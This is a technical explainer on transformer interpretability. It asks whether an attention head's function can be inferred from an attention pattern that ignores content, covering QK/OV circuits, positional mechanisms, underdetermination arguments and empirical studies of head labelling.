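# Can an attention head's function be recovered from its attention pattern when the pattern ignores content?

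## How an attention head works and when its pattern ignores content

A transformer, the kind of neural network behind most large language models, processes text as a sequence of tokens, each a word or part of a word. Its attention heads carry information from one position in the sequence to another. Each head has an attention pattern, a table of weights showing how much it reads from each earlier position. The pattern is easy to plot, so researchers often use it as their first clue to what a head does. Some heads, though, have nearly the same pattern for every text. They read the previous token, the first token, or a broad average of everything so far. It is much less clear what researchers can learn about these heads from their patterns.

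### From tokens to the head's output

A transformer turns the token at each position into a vector, a list of numbers. Each layer reads this vector and adds its output to it, so the vector is the sum of the token's embedding and the outputs of earlier layers at that position. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call it the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. Each attention layer contains several heads that work in parallel. The multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) between attention layers process each position separately, so only the heads move information between positions.

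Write x_j for the residual stream at position j, as a row of numbers. A head multiplies it by three learned matrices to get a query q_j = x_j W_Q, a key k_j = x_j W_K and a value v_j = x_j W_V. The query at position i and the key at position j together give a score, and the scores give the attention weights:

s_ij = (q_i · k_j) / √d

A_ij = exp(s_ij) / Σ_{m≤i} exp(s_im)

Here d is the length of the query vector. The second line, the softmax, makes the weights positive and makes each row of A sum to one. The sum stops at i because in these models a position can read only itself and what came before. The head then averages the values using those weights, and a fourth matrix, the output projection W_O, maps the average back to the size of the residual stream. Multiplying the last two matrices together first gives the whole head in one line:

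z_i = Σ_{j≤i} A_ij x_j W_OV, where W_OV = W_V W_O

The vector z_i is the head's message, the thing it adds to the residual stream at position i. (Elhage and colleagues use column vectors, so in their notation the product is W_O W_V. They also leave out bias terms and fold the rescaling before each layer into the weights, and the formula above does the same.)

The formula has two parts that come from different weights. W_Q and W_K affect the message only through A. Elhage and colleagues call them the QK circuit, which determines where the head reads. W_V and W_O make up the OV circuit, which determines what the head writes for each source it reads. A thought experiment in their paper illustrates this separation. If we run a model with only attention layers, record every attention pattern, and run it again with those patterns fixed, the output of the second run is a linear function of the tokens,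 because all the nonlinearity was in forming the patterns.

An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies the token that followed it, so after "a b c a b" it raises the probability of "c". It needs a previous-token head in an earlier layer, which writes at each position which token came before. Without that information, the key at "c" could not match the current "b".

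### When a pattern ignores content

A head's pattern is content-independent for texts of a given length if there is one table a(i, j) such that A_ij = a(i, j) for every text of that length. The pattern then depends only on positions, so changing the words does not affect it. Many models put a special beginning-of-sequence (BOS) token at the start of every text. For these models, the BOS token stays fixed and only the rest of the text varies.

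Real heads meet this definition only approximately, so one needs a measure of how far they miss it. A convenient one is the total variation distance between two rows of attention weights:

TV = ½ Σ_j |A_ij − A′_ij|

This distance is the share of attention that has moved to other positions. It is 0 when the rows are identical and 1 when they do not overlap. *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons* (Gibson, 2025) used it to compare a head's true pattern with an approximation, but it works just as well for comparing the same head on two texts. The test is to run many sequences of equal length through the model, hold i fixed, and average the distance between the rows.

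Feeding a model random tokens tests whether a head's pattern depends on meaning. Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying the Slash Pattern in Attention*, did this with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Llama3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-7B. They first selected heads that gave an average of at least a tenth of their attention on long real documents to one fixed distance, from zero to four positions back. Then they fed the models 500 sequences of 6,000 tokens drawn uniformly from the vocabulary. Most of the heads kept more than half of their average weight at the same distance, and in general the weights were comparable to those on real text or higher. So the stripe in these patterns does not depend on meaning. The result is weaker evidence that the whole pattern stays the same, because a tenth is a low threshold and an average over positions can hide rows that changed a lot. Comparing whole rows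 avoids both problems.

An induction head can appear to ignore content in a random-token test for two reasons. First, Elhage and colleagues found that an induction head attends to the first token when there is no earlier occurrence to match, so on random tokens with few repeats it would look like a head that always attends to the first token. Second, the standard probe for finding induction heads is a random block followed by a copy of itself. *What Survives the Reset* (Fittschen, Messner and colleagues, 2026) uses blocks of 128 tokens, so from the second block, an induction head always attends exactly 127 positions back, which looks like a fixed offset. A fair test also needs ordinary and shuffled text, where repeats fall in different places.

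Shuffling also helps define more precisely what a head responds to. In *Decoupling Positional and Symbolic Attention Behavior in Transformers*, Urrutia, Salas and colleagues (2025) call a head positional on an input if the score at each position stays the same when the earlier key vectors swap places, and symbolic if each key vector keeps its score when it moves. They prove that a head can be both only when its attention is uniform. Let D_pos be the average squared change in the score at a position when another key moves in, and D_sym the average squared change in a key's score when it moves elsewhere. Then the variance of the scores over the earlier positions is at most D_pos + D_sym, so if both are zero, every earlier position gets the same score.

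Their definition is looser than content independence because it allows the pattern to depend on the query. For example, in *Positional versus Symbolic Attention Heads*, Urrutia, Sanchez Macias and colleagues (2026) trained a small transformer on sequences where a number token gives how many steps back to go. The heads that do this count as positional because swapping the earlier tokens does not change where they attend. But replacing a "2" with a "4" at the current position does. For a pattern to ignore content altogether, it has to be independent of the current token as well as the tokens the head attends to.

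Patterns that come close to this are mostly of three kinds:

- A previous-token head puts most of its attention one position back. The name describes the pattern and makes no claim about the function.
- A first-token head puts most of its attention on the first position, usually the BOS token. That position is then called an attention sink, and some heads use it as a resting place when they find nothing to match.
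- A broad head spreads its attention over many earlier positions. In the first layer of GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI language model, Gibson found some heads whose positional preference fades slowly with distance and others that weight all positions about equally. A further group favours nearby positions.

Other offsets occur too. Cheng and colleagues found heads that read two positions back and much fainter stripes at distances of more than a thousand positions.

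Type-predictable patterns are easy to confuse with positional ones. They depend on which tokens are present but not on what the tokens mean in context. The simplest case is a head that attends to earlier copies of the current token. Predicting its pattern requires knowing the tokens, not just their positions, but doesn't require understanding the text. Induction heads are also type-predictable, and Elhage and colleagues showed them working on repeated sequences of random tokens. Sometimes a positional head and a token-matching head produce the same pattern. A head can attend to its own position because of where that position is, or because the token there matches itself. Fittschen and colleagues built token-matching heads by hand, and one of them put 81% of its attention on the current position. Only text with recurring tokens would distinguish such a head from a positional one, since the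 token-matching head should also attend to the earlier copies.

### How a model builds such a pattern

The scores are computed from x_i and x_j, which both carry a lot of information about the text. For the pattern to ignore that information, the queries and keys have to come from a part of each vector that is nearly the same at every token, and position has to enter the scores some other way, which depends on the model.

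GPT-2 adds a learned position vector to each token's embedding before the first layer. Elhage and colleagues explain how a head can use vectors like these to read at a fixed offset. If the position vectors follow sine waves, a shift by a fixed number of positions amounts to a rotation, and the QK circuit can apply that rotation so that the query at i best matches the key at i − 1. Gibson separates the two influences for heads in GPT-2 Small's first layer:

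A_ij ≈ p_ij c_ij / Σ_{m≤i} p_im c_im

Here p_ij is the positional kernel, the pattern the head would have if all tokens were alike, and c_ij is a multiplier that depends on the source token and the current token. If the multiplier is the same for every source, it cancels and only the kernel remains. For the six broad heads that Gibson studied, this approximation typically misplaces only about 5% of the attention. The kernels depend only weakly on the current token. The multipliers vary somewhat, and L0H0, L0H6 and L0H8 give extra weight to stop words (very common words such as "the").

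Many newer models use rotary position embedding (RoPE) instead. It splits each query and key into pairs of numbers and rotates each pair by an angle proportional to the token's position, with a different speed for each pair. The score then depends on the unrotated query, the unrotated key and the distance between them. If the query and key are the same for all tokens, distance is the only thing left:

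s(Δ) = Σ_p a_p cos(θ_p Δ − φ_p), where Δ = i − j

The speed of pair p is θ_p, and a_p and φ_p are constants. No token appears in the formula. If the sum peaks sharply at Δ = 1, the head is a previous-token head.

Cheng and colleagues checked whether real queries and keys are that uniform. In each of their three models, for the heads with fixed-distance stripes, a single direction accounted on average for more than 90% of the squared size of the queries, the keys, or both. This strongly supports the mechanism, but if only one of the two is that uniform, the other can still carry some content. Vectors that share a direction can also differ in length, which would make the attention sharper for some tokens than for others. A related theorem in *Why Attention Patterns Exist* (2026) shows that if queries and keys change little from one token to the next, the scores barely change when both positions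 move forward by one. This produces diagonal stripes within a text but does not by itself guarantee the same stripes in a different text.

Fittschen and colleagues studied one such head, L1H8, in a model with 127 million parameters. It puts 99% of its attention on the previous token, and its queries and keys are 97–98% constant across tokens. Most of that constant comes from the first layer's MLP, which adds a similar vector at every position. When they set the MLP's output to zero, attention to the previous token fell to 3%. When they instead replaced the output with its average, which keeps the constant but removes token-specific information, attention returned to 100%. The fast-rotating pairs place the peak at a distance of one, and removing them reduced attention to the previous token to 8%. The slow pairs lower the scores of all keys about equally, which keeps other distances from competing,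 and removing them reduced it to 75%.

The constant can have other origins. Cheng and colleagues found that in the first layers of Gemma-7B and Llama3-8B, token embeddings all have a component in a common direction, which the query and key weights pick out. In Qwen2.5-7B, large bias terms produce the constant.

Most heads are less clear-cut than L1H8. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey, 2026) traces previous-token attention in a small model to a query component and a key component that are active on almost every token. Yet the head with the strongest previous-token pattern puts only about 60% of its attention on the previous token, and part of the rest goes to punctuation and other boundaries in the text. Urrutia and colleagues (2025) found that L12H0 in Gemma-2-2b scores fairly high as both positional and symbolic, and that different rotation speeds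 are responsible for each. Content independence is a matter of degree, and it can hold for only part of a head's pattern.

One way to measure how much the leftover variation matters is to give a head the same pattern, its own average, for every text. *When Can Attention Heads Be Statically Defined?* (2026) reports on language models with some heads fixed this way. Fixing the quarter of heads whose attention varied least raised perplexity, a measure of prediction error, by about 0.2%, and fixing a random quarter raised it by nearly twice as much. Fixing three quarters raised it by about 2.6%. The heads in the least variable quarter were mostly in early layers and attended broadly, placing 19% of their attention on the most recent 64 tokens, against 41% for the other heads in those layers. Removing them was worse than fixing their patterns, so a head can contribute to the model's predictions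 even when its pattern holds no information about the text. However, the patterns were fixed during pretraining, so the remaining heads may have learned to partly compensate.

### What counts as the head's function

A head's function consists of what its message encodes, which later parts of the model use that message, and what they use it for. A previous-token head's message might encode the identity of the preceding token, or only a property of it such as its part of speech. In the induction pair, the message encodes the preceding token and the induction head uses it to find a match. Elhage and colleagues warn that without knowing about the induction head's use of the message, "one would totally misunderstand the role of the previous token head". If a different component used the same message, the previous-token head would have a different function even though its own weights were unchanged.

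In *Progress on Attention*, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues treat where information moves and what information moves as separate questions. Because the two circuits have separate weights, the equations allow any answer to the first question to go with any answer to the second, but training might still couple them. Jermyn and colleagues compared models that learn both jointly with models that learn them separately, and concluded that the two are probably coupled in practice, though they call the work preliminary and part of the evidence weak. If the coupling is real, a pattern could be a useful hint about the message even though it does not determine it. This leaves open whether A reveals the content of the message or its use when A is the same for every text.

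## What the equations let a pattern reveal

If a head's pattern is the same for every text, nobody can work out the head's function from the pattern alone. The argument for this uses only the formula for the message, z_i = Σ_{j≤i} A_ij x_j W_OV:

1. The message depends on W_OV as well as on the pattern A.
2. W_OV plays no part in computing A.
3. Watching a content-independent A on more texts adds no information.

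It follows that any W_OV is compatible with the pattern.

A head's W_OV plays no part in that head's own A. The head's message goes only to later layers, so it can't change the pattern that produced it. When a model generates text, its output comes back as new tokens, but a content-independent pattern doesn't depend on what those tokens are.

Elhage and colleagues showed that, because of this separation, what a head writes for a source token in models with a single attention layer does not depend on which token attends to it. A head that attends to "keep" and raises the probability of both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" must therefore also raise the probability of "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". The researchers often found such errors.

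Only the third step is specific to content-independent heads. For any head, replacing W_OV with another matrix would leave all of that head's patterns unchanged, so the patterns determine none of W_OV's free parameters. In BERT, a Google language model from 2018, the residual stream has 768 numbers per position and each head's value vectors have 64. W_OV is then a 768 × 768 matrix of rank at most 64, which has 64 × (768 + 768 − 64) = 94,208 free parameters.

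### One pattern, four messages

Suppose a model knows two tokens, "red" with the vector (1, 0) and "blue" with the vector (0, 1). It reads the text "red blue red", and one of its heads has a perfect previous-token pattern. Position 2 reads "red" and position 3 reads "blue". (Position 1 has nothing before it, so it reads itself.) Suppose also that the model's output layer takes the first coordinate as the score for "red" coming next and the second as the score for "blue". Here are four possible OV matrices:

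| W_OV | Message at position 2 | Message at position 3 | Direct effect on the prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | Promotes the token the head read |
| Minus identity | (−1, 0) | (0, −1) | Suppresses the token the head read |
| Zero | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | None |
| Swap the coordinates | (0, 1) | (1, 0) | Promotes the other token |

A plot of the attention pattern would look identical in all four cases.

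The same thing happens with other fixed patterns. If a head attends only to the current position, the identity matrix doubles the vector there, while minus identity cancels it, since x_i − x_i = 0. Elhage and colleagues noticed real heads that attend mostly to the current token and whose output weights tend to negate what they read. They suggested that these heads might delete information to free up space in the residual stream.

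### One message, several uses

If the OV matrix is still the identity, position 3 always receives (0, 1), meaning "the previous token was blue". Suppose a later component responds to the dot product of this message with some vector r. With the same pattern and OV matrix, the message raises the component's response by 1 if r is (0, 1), lowers it by 1 if r is (0, −1), and has no effect if r is (1, 0).

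In a real transformer there are many possible readers. Elhage and colleagues distinguish three ways for a later head to use an earlier head's message:

- In its keys, the message affects which positions other positions attend to. An induction head uses the previous-token message this way.
- In its queries, the message affects where the position that received it looks next.
- In its values, the later head carries the message on to another position.

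An MLP could also combine the message with the current token to recognise the pair "blue red", or the output layer could use the message directly. Several of these can happen at once.

The reader can reverse the apparent meaning of W_OV. A W_OV of minus the identity followed by a reader with r = (0, −1) has the same effect as the identity followed by a reader with r = (0, 1). So a negative W_OV shows suppression only relative to a particular reader. This is less of a problem for direct effects on the prediction, because every head writes to the same output layer.

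### What the pattern does fix

The pattern limits where the message can come from. If A_ij is zero, nothing at position j can reach position i through this head. But a softmax never gives exactly zero. Source j contributes A_ij x_j W_OV, so a small weight on a long vector can matter more than a large weight on a short one. *Attention Weight Is Not Information Flow*, a blog post, describes a small model that learned to look up a bit at a given memory address. Flipping the addressed bit changed the output about 99.5% of the time, and flipping any other bit changed it about 0.5% of the time. Yet for most addresses, the final position barely concentrated its attention on the addressed bit.

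A position can also hold information from tokens other than its own. Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019) found in *On Identifiability in Transformers* that BERT's layers heavily mix information from different tokens, although a position's own token usually remains the largest single contributor. A previous-token head in a late layer could therefore pass on information about a much earlier word.

A head that averages uniformly over all tokens so far loses word order. Its message is (1/i) Σ_{j≤i} x_j W_OV, which doesn't depend on the order of the vectors x_j. In the toy model, "red red blue" and "red blue red" both average to (2/3, 1/3) before W_OV acts, so the head's output is the same for both, whatever W_OV is. Adding position vectors to the tokens, as GPT-2 does, doesn't help in the first layer (ignoring the rescaling before it), because the sum of the position vectors is the same for every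 order. In later layers, x_j may already contain information about order, such as which token came before, and an average can preserve it. A pattern that fades with distance can also preserve information about order, because it gives recent tokens more weight.

If every position attends only to position 1, the message at position i is A_i1 x_1 W_OV, so every position receives a multiple of the same vector. When position 1 always holds the BOS token, that vector is also the same in every text, because position 1 can't attend to later positions. A content-independent head like this gives later layers no information about the text, whatever its W_OV. It might still add a useful constant, whose size depends on W_OV. Real first-token heads also put some attention on other positions, and that attention can carry information about the text.

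Finally, a head with a fixed pattern can't choose its sources by their content. In *Is Random Attention Sufficient for Sequence Modeling?* (2025), Dong, Noci and colleagues tested how much this matters across a whole model by replacing every attention pattern with a random matrix, drawn before training and never changed. The rest of the model could still learn ten-digit addition (100% accuracy, against 99% for an ordinary transformer), recognise balanced parentheses (96% for both) and classify Yelp reviews as positive or negative (93% against 91%). But the random-pattern model scored 11% at finding the value paired with a given key among up to 30 pairs, while the ordinary transformer scored 100%.

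These results are good evidence for both halves of the argument. The random matrices could not contain information about the task, so everything specific to addition or to reviews had to be in other weights. Retrieval failed because no head in the model could select by content. A fixed head can still contribute to retrieval in a model that also has ordinary heads, as a previous-token head does when an induction head uses its output. The comparison with real heads is loose because the random matrices can have negative weights, unlike a softmax.

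Hand-designed fixed patterns also work. *Fixed Encoder Self-Attention Patterns in Transformer-Based Machine Translation* (2020) reports competitive translation quality across several language pairs when the encoder, the part of the model that reads the source sentence, uses patterns based only on token position.

### What a content-dependent pattern adds

A pattern that depends on content gives researchers more evidence about what a head does, because each new text provides another example of which tokens the head attends to. From enough examples, they can infer the rule the head follows, as with induction heads.

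An induction head attends to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token. This pattern narrows the head's plausible functions, because it would be odd for a head to attend to that token if it had no bearing on what comes next. By contrast, the previous token is relevant to spelling, grammar, common word pairs and much else, so a head that always attends to it could have many functions, and its pattern suggests very little about which.

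Even a complete selection rule doesn't determine a head's function, because the head could promote the token it attends to or suppress it. *Query-Key and Output-Value Circuits*, a set of online notes, explains that copying and suppression heads differ in the OV circuit, which raises or lowers the score of the attended token. Two such heads could have the same attention pattern on every text.

### Different patterns can give the same message

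Conversely, the message does not always determine the pattern, as Brunner and colleagues proved for long enough sequences. Let T be the matrix whose rows are the vectors x_j W_OV, and let a be one row of attention weights, so that the message is aT. T has n rows, one for each source, but its rank is at most d_v, the length of a value vector. If n > d_v, some nonzero row vector ã satisfies ãT = 0. Adding ã to a changes the attention but not the message.

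The new weights must also form a valid attention pattern. They must sum to one, which removes one more dimension, so the condition becomes n > d_v + 1. They can usually be kept positive too, because softmax weights are all above zero and a small enough ã keeps them there. BERT's value vectors have 64 dimensions, so the result applies to inputs of 66 or more tokens. In a causal model, n is the number of positions the current one can attend to.

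In the toy model, d_v is 2, so four tokens are enough for two different attention patterns to produce the same output. With "red blue red blue" and the identity matrix, putting a quarter of the attention on each token gives (½, ½), and so does putting half on each of the last two. The first pattern is broad and the second is local, but because their outputs are identical, which one the head used cannot affect any later component.

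The main exception is a head that puts all its attention on one source. An alternative then exists only if that source's vector is a weighted average of other sources' vectors. A very sharp previous-token pattern is therefore closer to being unique than a broad one.

Bhardwaj, Majumder and colleagues (2021) objected in *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification* that the proof ignores how heads produce their weights. The scores come from products of queries and keys, so the rank of the score table can't exceed the length of a key. They generated 1,000 random alternative patterns for each of a sample of movie reviews with 66 to 128 tokens, and every pattern needed scores of a higher rank than the head's 64-number keys could produce. This makes the problem look less serious, but a more careful search might find alternatives that the head could produce. They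 also accepted that attention weights are still not always unique.

Brunner and colleagues suggested removing the part of the attention that has no effect on the message, and called the rest effective attention. In BERT's middle layers, this removed a large peak of attention on the separator token. Effective attention can include negative weights, which are hard to interpret. Naim and Asher (2024), in *On explaining with attention matrices*, changed the method so that the weights still sum to one. They argued that the weights are then never negative, but they can still be negative. For example, if four sources have the values 0, 1, 2 and 3 and nearly all the attention is on the first, their method gives weights of about 0.7, 0.4, 0.1 and −0.2.

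Neither method can recover a head's function from the pattern alone, because both need T, which contains W_OV and the vectors from the text. Even if A is the same for every text, its effective version can change from one text to the next.

### The debate over attention as explanation

These results belong to a wider debate about whether attention weights explain a model's predictions. The debate began with models that add a single attention layer to a recurrent network, which processes text one word at a time. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, trained such models on tasks including text classification and question answering. They then checked two things that should hold if attention shows which words were responsible for a prediction.

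Jain and Wallace tested two expectations about attention. The first was that it should agree with other measures of a word's importance. On the classification tasks, its rank correlation with a gradient-based measure averaged only 0.08 to 0.47. In simpler models that process each word separately, it was 0.65 to 0.81. The second expectation was that different attention should lead to different predictions. Jain and Wallace shuffled the weights and also searched for weights as different as possible from the originals, but the prediction often hardly changed. For one negative film review, they could move the attention from "waste" to "was" and get the same score. There were exceptions, such as patients whom the model classified as diabetic, where a few words seemed to be decisive.

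Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) replied in *Attention is not not Explanation* that attention weights cannot be swapped at will, because the model learned them together with its other layers. Jain and Wallace had found new weights for each text separately, without showing that any trained model would produce them. Wiegreffe and Pinter therefore trained whole models to make the same predictions with different attention weights. They succeeded on several tasks, but the weights could not change as much as in Jain and Wallace's experiment without affecting predictions.

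Wiegreffe and Pinter also tested whether the attention weights helped a simpler model that sees each word without its context. On film reviews, the model's F1 score (a measure of accuracy that goes up to 1) was 0.905 with the original attention, 0.863 with uniform attention and 0.700 with the adversarial attention. The original weights had evidently captured some information about which words matter. On one of the four datasets, however, the adversarial weights did as well as the original ones, and Wiegreffe and Pinter agreed that researchers should be wary of treating attention as the one true explanation.

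"Attention is not not Explanation" includes a baseline of models trained with attention fixed to a uniform average. These models nearly matched ordinary ones at telling hockey from baseball posts (0.934 against 0.942) and business from world news (0.960 against 0.964), but did clearly worse at detecting diabetes in medical notes (0.706 against 0.775). Because the attention pattern was the same for every task, it could not be used to tell which task a model was doing.

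The debate was about which words explain a prediction, not what a head does. Jain and Wallace changed the attention and kept the rest of the model, while in the underdetermination argument the attention stays fixed and W_OV changes. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) notes that both sides of the debate relied mainly on experiments. The underdetermination argument is algebra, so it doesn't depend on the task or model. But Wiegreffe and Pinter's objection applies to it too, because the possible combinations of A and W_OV may be very different from the ones that training produces.

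### Training could link the pattern to the function

This is the best reply to the argument. Training adjusts the QK and OV circuits to reduce the same prediction error, so some combinations may be common and others rare. Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025), in *Gradient Dynamics of Attention*, worked out how the two affect each other in a single head. Let L be the prediction error and u_i its gradient with respect to the head's averaged value at position i. Then:

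∂L/∂s_ij = A_ij (b_ij − Σ_k A_ik b_ik), where b_ij = u_i · v_j

∂L/∂v_j = Σ_i A_ij u_i

Training moves scores and values against these gradients, and the two changes reinforce each other. The score for a source goes up if its value reduces the error more than the average source's value does. Each value moves in the direction that reduces the error at the positions attending to it, in proportion to how much they attend.

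For a perfect previous-token head, the second equation means that a token's value changes only in response to errors one position later. W_OV therefore learns whatever the previous token can usefully contribute at that later position. This constrains the head's function, but u_i also depends on what the rest of the model already supplies, so two heads with the same pattern can have different remaining errors to correct and learn different messages. In the small language model that Braun and colleagues studied, the heads involved in previous-token behaviour mostly wrote to different parts of the residual stream.

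In the first equation, the gradient for every score is zero once all the attention is on one source, because the average is then that source's own b_ij and the other weights are zero. The values can still change, so a head could keep learning what to write long after its pattern had settled, and the pattern would not show this. Agarwal and colleagues report that attention often stabilises early while values continue to improve, but their equations cover one head that feeds directly into the prediction, and their experiments use synthetic tasks.

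How closely attention patterns and functions go together in trained language models is an empirical question, and there is evidence that a head can have one without the other. *Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads* (Xu, 2026) compared them at different stages of training in models with about a billion parameters. In two models, first-token heads were already important for the model's predictions roughly 2 billion training tokens before their attention pattern formed. At one checkpoint, previous-token heads had a sharp pattern, but removing them did no more damage than removing random heads. Despite such exceptions, a pattern could still predict function better than chance across many heads.

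## What studies of attention patterns alone have found

Researchers often name heads after their patterns because patterns are easy to collect. They can run a model on some text, average the attention weights and sort every head by the result, without looking at W_OV or removing any part of the model. Such studies have found a lot of structure, most of it in heads whose patterns depend on content.

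### Labelling heads by score

In *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019) proposed an influential early rule for identifying positional heads. They studied the encoders of models that translate English into Russian, German or French, and called a head positional if its largest attention weight fell on the same relative position at least 90% of the time. That position was always the previous or the next token, since an encoder can also read ahead. In every positional head the largest weight averaged more than 0.8, so attention was concentrated on one token.

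Positional heads were also among the most important. Voita and colleagues traced the score of each predicted word back through the network to estimate how much each head contributed, and positional heads mostly ranked near the top of their layers. They then trained the models further with a penalty for every head still in use. Removing 38 of the 48 encoder heads in an English–Russian model lowered its BLEU score, a measure of translation quality, by only 0.15 points. Heads with clear positional or syntactic patterns stayed in use longest.

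These were small translation models, and today's language models work differently, so the ranking is mainly of historical interest. It also measures only how much a head matters, and an important head could be sending almost any information. Voita and colleagues listed "positional" as a function, but one of their checks suggests that a positional pattern could serve many functions. They counted a head as syntactic only if it found, for example, a noun's adjective clearly more often than a rule that always picks the most common relative position. For adjectives, that rule was right 72% of the time on one dataset and 80% on subtitles. A head that always reads the same neighbour could therefore be supplying nouns with their adjectives, or doing something unrelated with the same pattern.

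Current studies mostly use average weights. For a text of n tokens, the previous-token score is the average weight one position back:

previous-token score = 1/(n − 1) · Σ_{i=2}^{n} A_{i,i−1}

For a repeated block of N tokens, the induction score is the average weight that the second copy puts N − 1 positions back:

induction score = 1/(N − 1) · Σ_{i=N+1}^{2N−1} A_{i,i−N+1}

*Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning* (2026) uses this second formula with N = 1,000. Fittschen and colleagues set the threshold at 0.5 for previous-token heads and 0.3 for induction heads, where chance is about 0.008. S, Sojitra and Chauhan (2026) are less strict in *Through the Bottleneck*, labeling five heads with scores between 0.19 and 0.25 as induction heads, although they measured these scores on children's stories instead of repeated random tokens.

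Labels based on attention patterns are fairly stable across text positions and definitions. In *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, Xu (2026) looked at the last position of each text and found nine previous-token heads among the 30 top-ranked heads of a GPT-2-style model. Seven kept the label at all five positions Xu checked. Some researchers identify induction heads by their attention to the earlier copy of the current token, others by their attention to the token after that copy. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), switching between these two definitions left 87% of head labels unchanged.

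A larger problem is that a label can describe a tendency but leave out most of a head's attention. *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* (2026) sorts the attention of all 1,024 heads in Mistral-7B, excluding attention sinks, into a dozen operations such as reading the previous token. For the median head, the best-fitting operation accounts for less than a quarter of this attention.

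### Predicting errors from many patterns at once

The best case for using patterns as evidence comes from analysing thousands of them together. In *Automated Attention Pattern Discovery at Scale in Large Language Models*, Katzy, Popescu and colleagues (2026) treated attention patterns as images. The patterns came from three StarCoder2 code-completion models (3, 7 and 15 billion parameters). For each model, the researchers trained a masked autoencoder, a vision model that sees half the patches of an image and learns to fill in the rest. Training used 72 million patterns, all from correct completions. Because a few tokens receive most of the attention, the researchers first took the logarithm of every attention weight. Without this step, the autoencoder failed to reconstruct the main patterns.

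Autoencoders trained on one model's patterns also worked on patterns from the other two. Their average error was 0.0071 to 0.0076 on the model they were trained on and 0.0076 to 0.0101 on the others. The three models evidently produce similar kinds of pattern, but they belong to one family, so this is only modest evidence about language models in general.

Katzy and colleagues then tested whether attention patterns can be used to predict a model's mistakes. They ran the code models on ten kinds of Java completion, such as filling in a variable name or ending a line, and used the autoencoder to group each head's patterns into clusters. They then used a classifier to predict whether each completion was correct, given only the cluster that each head's pattern fell into. Half the completions were correct, so guessing would give 50% accuracy. The classifier's accuracy was between 55% and 60% for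 several tasks, including variable names and text strings, and just over 70% for line endings in the largest model.

The researchers also used the classifier to choose heads to remove. They ranked heads by how strongly their patterns indicated a correct or an incorrect completion, and set the outputs of the highest-ranked ones to zero. They tested this on 1,000 completions the model had originally got right and 1,000 it had got wrong. The best result was for line endings in the largest model, where the number of correct completions rose by 271, the 13.6% gain they report. The gain would probably be smaller in ordinary use of a model that makes fewer mistakes, because there would be fewer errors to fix and more correct answers to lose.

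On text strings, the smallest model got everything wrong once it had lost 100 to 200 of its 720 heads, depending on which end of the ranking they came from. Removing random heads caused a more gradual decline, so the classifier had picked out heads that matter.

These results don't show what any one head writes, because the classifier isn't given that information. A pattern can predict a mistake simply because it reflects something about the text, such as how confusing the code is. Accuracy improved when the researchers removed a few heads whose patterns predicted mistakes, but it also improved when they removed a few whose patterns predicted correct answers. If the second group's patterns had shown that those heads were helping, removing them should have lowered accuracy. Katzy and colleagues say that their method finds patterns but doesn't explain them, and they recommend using it to choose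 which heads to study more closely.

They also don't separate fixed patterns from content-dependent ones. When they fed the models random tokens, they found few recognisable structures. Diagonal bands like those on real code remained, but distinctive square blocks disappeared. However, they only compared example images and did not use the comparison to sort the heads.

A head with exactly the same pattern on every text always falls into the same cluster, so it gives the classifier a feature that never changes and can't help distinguish correct completions from incorrect ones. The classifier's success must come from heads whose patterns vary, though a nearly fixed head might contribute a little, because taking logarithms magnifies differences between small weights. This is the best evidence available from analyzing many patterns together, but it hardly applies to content-independent heads.

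### Studying single heads closely

Researchers can learn more about an individual head by watching it on many different texts. Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *HeadVis*, present a tool for doing this and apply it to Claude Haiku 3.5, a language model made by Anthropic. One of their examples is an early-layer head that earlier research had linked to measuring the width of a line of text. Its attention patterns showed three behaviours:

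- From a line break, it attends to the previous line break.
- From the second part of a split word, it attends to the first, as from "ability" to "interpret" in "interpretability".
- From the last three digits of a year, it attends to the first digit, as from "776" to "1" in 1776.

The head's queries, keys and outputs also fell into three clusters that matched these behaviours, so the head probably does three separate jobs. The attention patterns alone had been enough to spot them.

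But when Luger and colleagues systematically put different years into the same sentence, the head attended strongly only for years from 1000 to 1986. They had not noticed this limit in ordinary text, where the examples fitted a simple rule covering every year from 1000 to 1999. Tracing the attention scores to the model's internal features had not revealed the limit either.

Two heads in the middle layers were harder to understand. One was known for choosing the answer to multiple-choice questions, but none of the texts that activated it most contained such a question, and its patterns gave only a vague idea of what it did. The researchers traced features through the head's weights, including its OV circuit, and tentatively concluded that the head copies content the model has already marked as relevant.

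The other head connects places and people. From "Madrid" it attended to Messi, who never played for Real Madrid, and not to Modrić, who did, which is evidence against the guess that it attends from a team to its own players. Luger and colleagues wrote 185 sentences that each listed five cities as belonging to one country, though one was foreign. In 98% of the sentences, the country's name attended more to the foreign city than to any of the other four.

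On ordinary text, this rule was much harder to see. In a passage about a trip to Zambia, the head attended from "Ivory" in "Ivory Coast" to an unrelated "a". An earlier head had written information about Zambia at that position, so the token alone did not explain the attention. Replacing "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia" reduced the attention from 0.87 to 0.08, as the rule predicts.

The researchers learned about all these heads from contrasts, such as attention to one city and not another. A content-independent pattern offers none.

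The line-width head shows how much would be lost if the pattern ignored content. In two of its three behaviours, those for split words and years, it attends one position back. The researchers could recognise these behaviours because the head does this only for certain tokens. Another head might also join split words and years but attend one position back everywhere, and its pattern would then be a diagonal stripe that revealed neither function.

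### Guessing from what similar heads do

Researchers can still make an informed guess about what a head with a fixed attention pattern does, based on what they know about other heads. For example, if they find a previous-token head in an early layer, they will usually suspect that it feeds induction heads.

In the small copying model in *Gaussian Match-and-Copy* (2026), first-layer heads became previous-token heads and second-layer heads became induction heads at about the same time, just as the model learned the task. When Fittschen and colleagues removed both previous-token heads from their model, the score of one induction head dropped from 0.70 to 0.01.

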